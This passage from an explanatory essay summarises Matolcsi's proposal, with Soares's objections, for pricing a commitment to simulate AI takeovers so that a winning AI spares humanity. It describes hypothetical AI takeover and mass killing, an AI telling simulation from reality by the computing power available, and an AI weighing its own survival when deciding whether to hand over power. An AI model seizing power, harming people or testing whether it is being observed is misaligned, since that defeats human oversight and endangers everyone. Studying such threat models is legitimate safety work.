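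The total bill depends on how often civilisations like ours succeed. Let w be that fraction, and suppose that each successful civilisation runs N simulations and pays R planets in each. For every AI that really takes over, there are wN/(1 − w) simulated ones. An AI that thinks it could equally well be any of them will spare people if

R × wN/(1 − w) > 1, or RN > (1 − w)/w.

RN is the total number of planets that a successful civilisation has to pay, and it has to exceed the odds against success:

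| Share of civilisations that succeed | Planets each successful one must pay |
|---|---|
| Half | More than 1 |
| 10% | More than 9 |
| 1% | More than 99 |
| One in a million | About a million |
| One in 2⁷⁵ | About 4 × 10²² |

The last row is based on an objection from Soares, whom Matolcsi quotes. Giving humanity a 20 per cent chance of success doesn't mean that a fifth of the possible futures turn out well, because the outcome may already be almost settled. If success needed 75 lucky coin tosses, the survivors could hardly get back a single star in exchange for everything they had. Matolcsi answers that the AI should consider every civilisation similar enough to ours, perhaps going back 200 years, and that the share of these that succeed is very unlikely to be so small.

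Soares also asks why simulators would reward mercy rather than, for example, filling the universe with corkscrews. Each simulation that rewarded an AI equally well for taking Earth would cancel the incentive from one that rewarded it for sparing people. Matolcsi thinks that Earth's descendants would have the most reason to simulate Earth, and that those friendly to people would have at least as much reason as hostile AIs. This is plausible, but it would be hard to check. Soares also expects an AI to recognize the real world by its enormous supply of computing power, so Matolcsi would require the AI to commit itself before it could run such tests.

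Sparing people might also take more than one planet's worth of resources. If the AI could expand faster by turning Earth into a factory, leaving people alone would delay it. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, and allows that competition from aliens could raise the loss to a hundred-millionth of all reachable resources. People would have to offer the AI correspondingly more in return. Matolcsi thinks enough of them would contribute, because they don't want their friends and families to die in the futures where AI wins.

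### Earth, or a few survivors

Even if the AI accepted this argument, many people might die during its takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the ten-planet reward in proportion to the number killed, but would still give the AI two planets if it permanently left some people alive and free. An AI that might win the whole universe would give up eight planets for even a slightly better chance of victory. The promise therefore gives it a reason not to kill people needlessly, but not enough reason to avoid a nuclear attack that would help it win. It also gives the AI a reason not to enslave the survivors, since they have to be free for it to receive the reward.

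People could get a much better deal from an AI that wanted only to survive, and could even regain control of their whole future. Matolcsi would guarantee the survival of a simulated AI that handed power to a successor aligned with people. A simulated AI that only spared people would have a 50 per cent chance of survival, and one that harmed them unnecessarily would have at most 25 per cent. Suppose an AI thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is in a simulation, and that it would be safe in the real world whatever it did. Its chance of survival is then 100 per cent if it hands over power, 60 per cent if it only spares people, and at most 40 per cent if it harms them unnecessarily.

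Soares considers a much smaller hope more realistic than these bargains. An AI might scan people's brains before killing everyone on Earth, in case it later met aliens who would pay for the scans. If those aliens were compassionate, they might bring the people back and give them somewhere to live.
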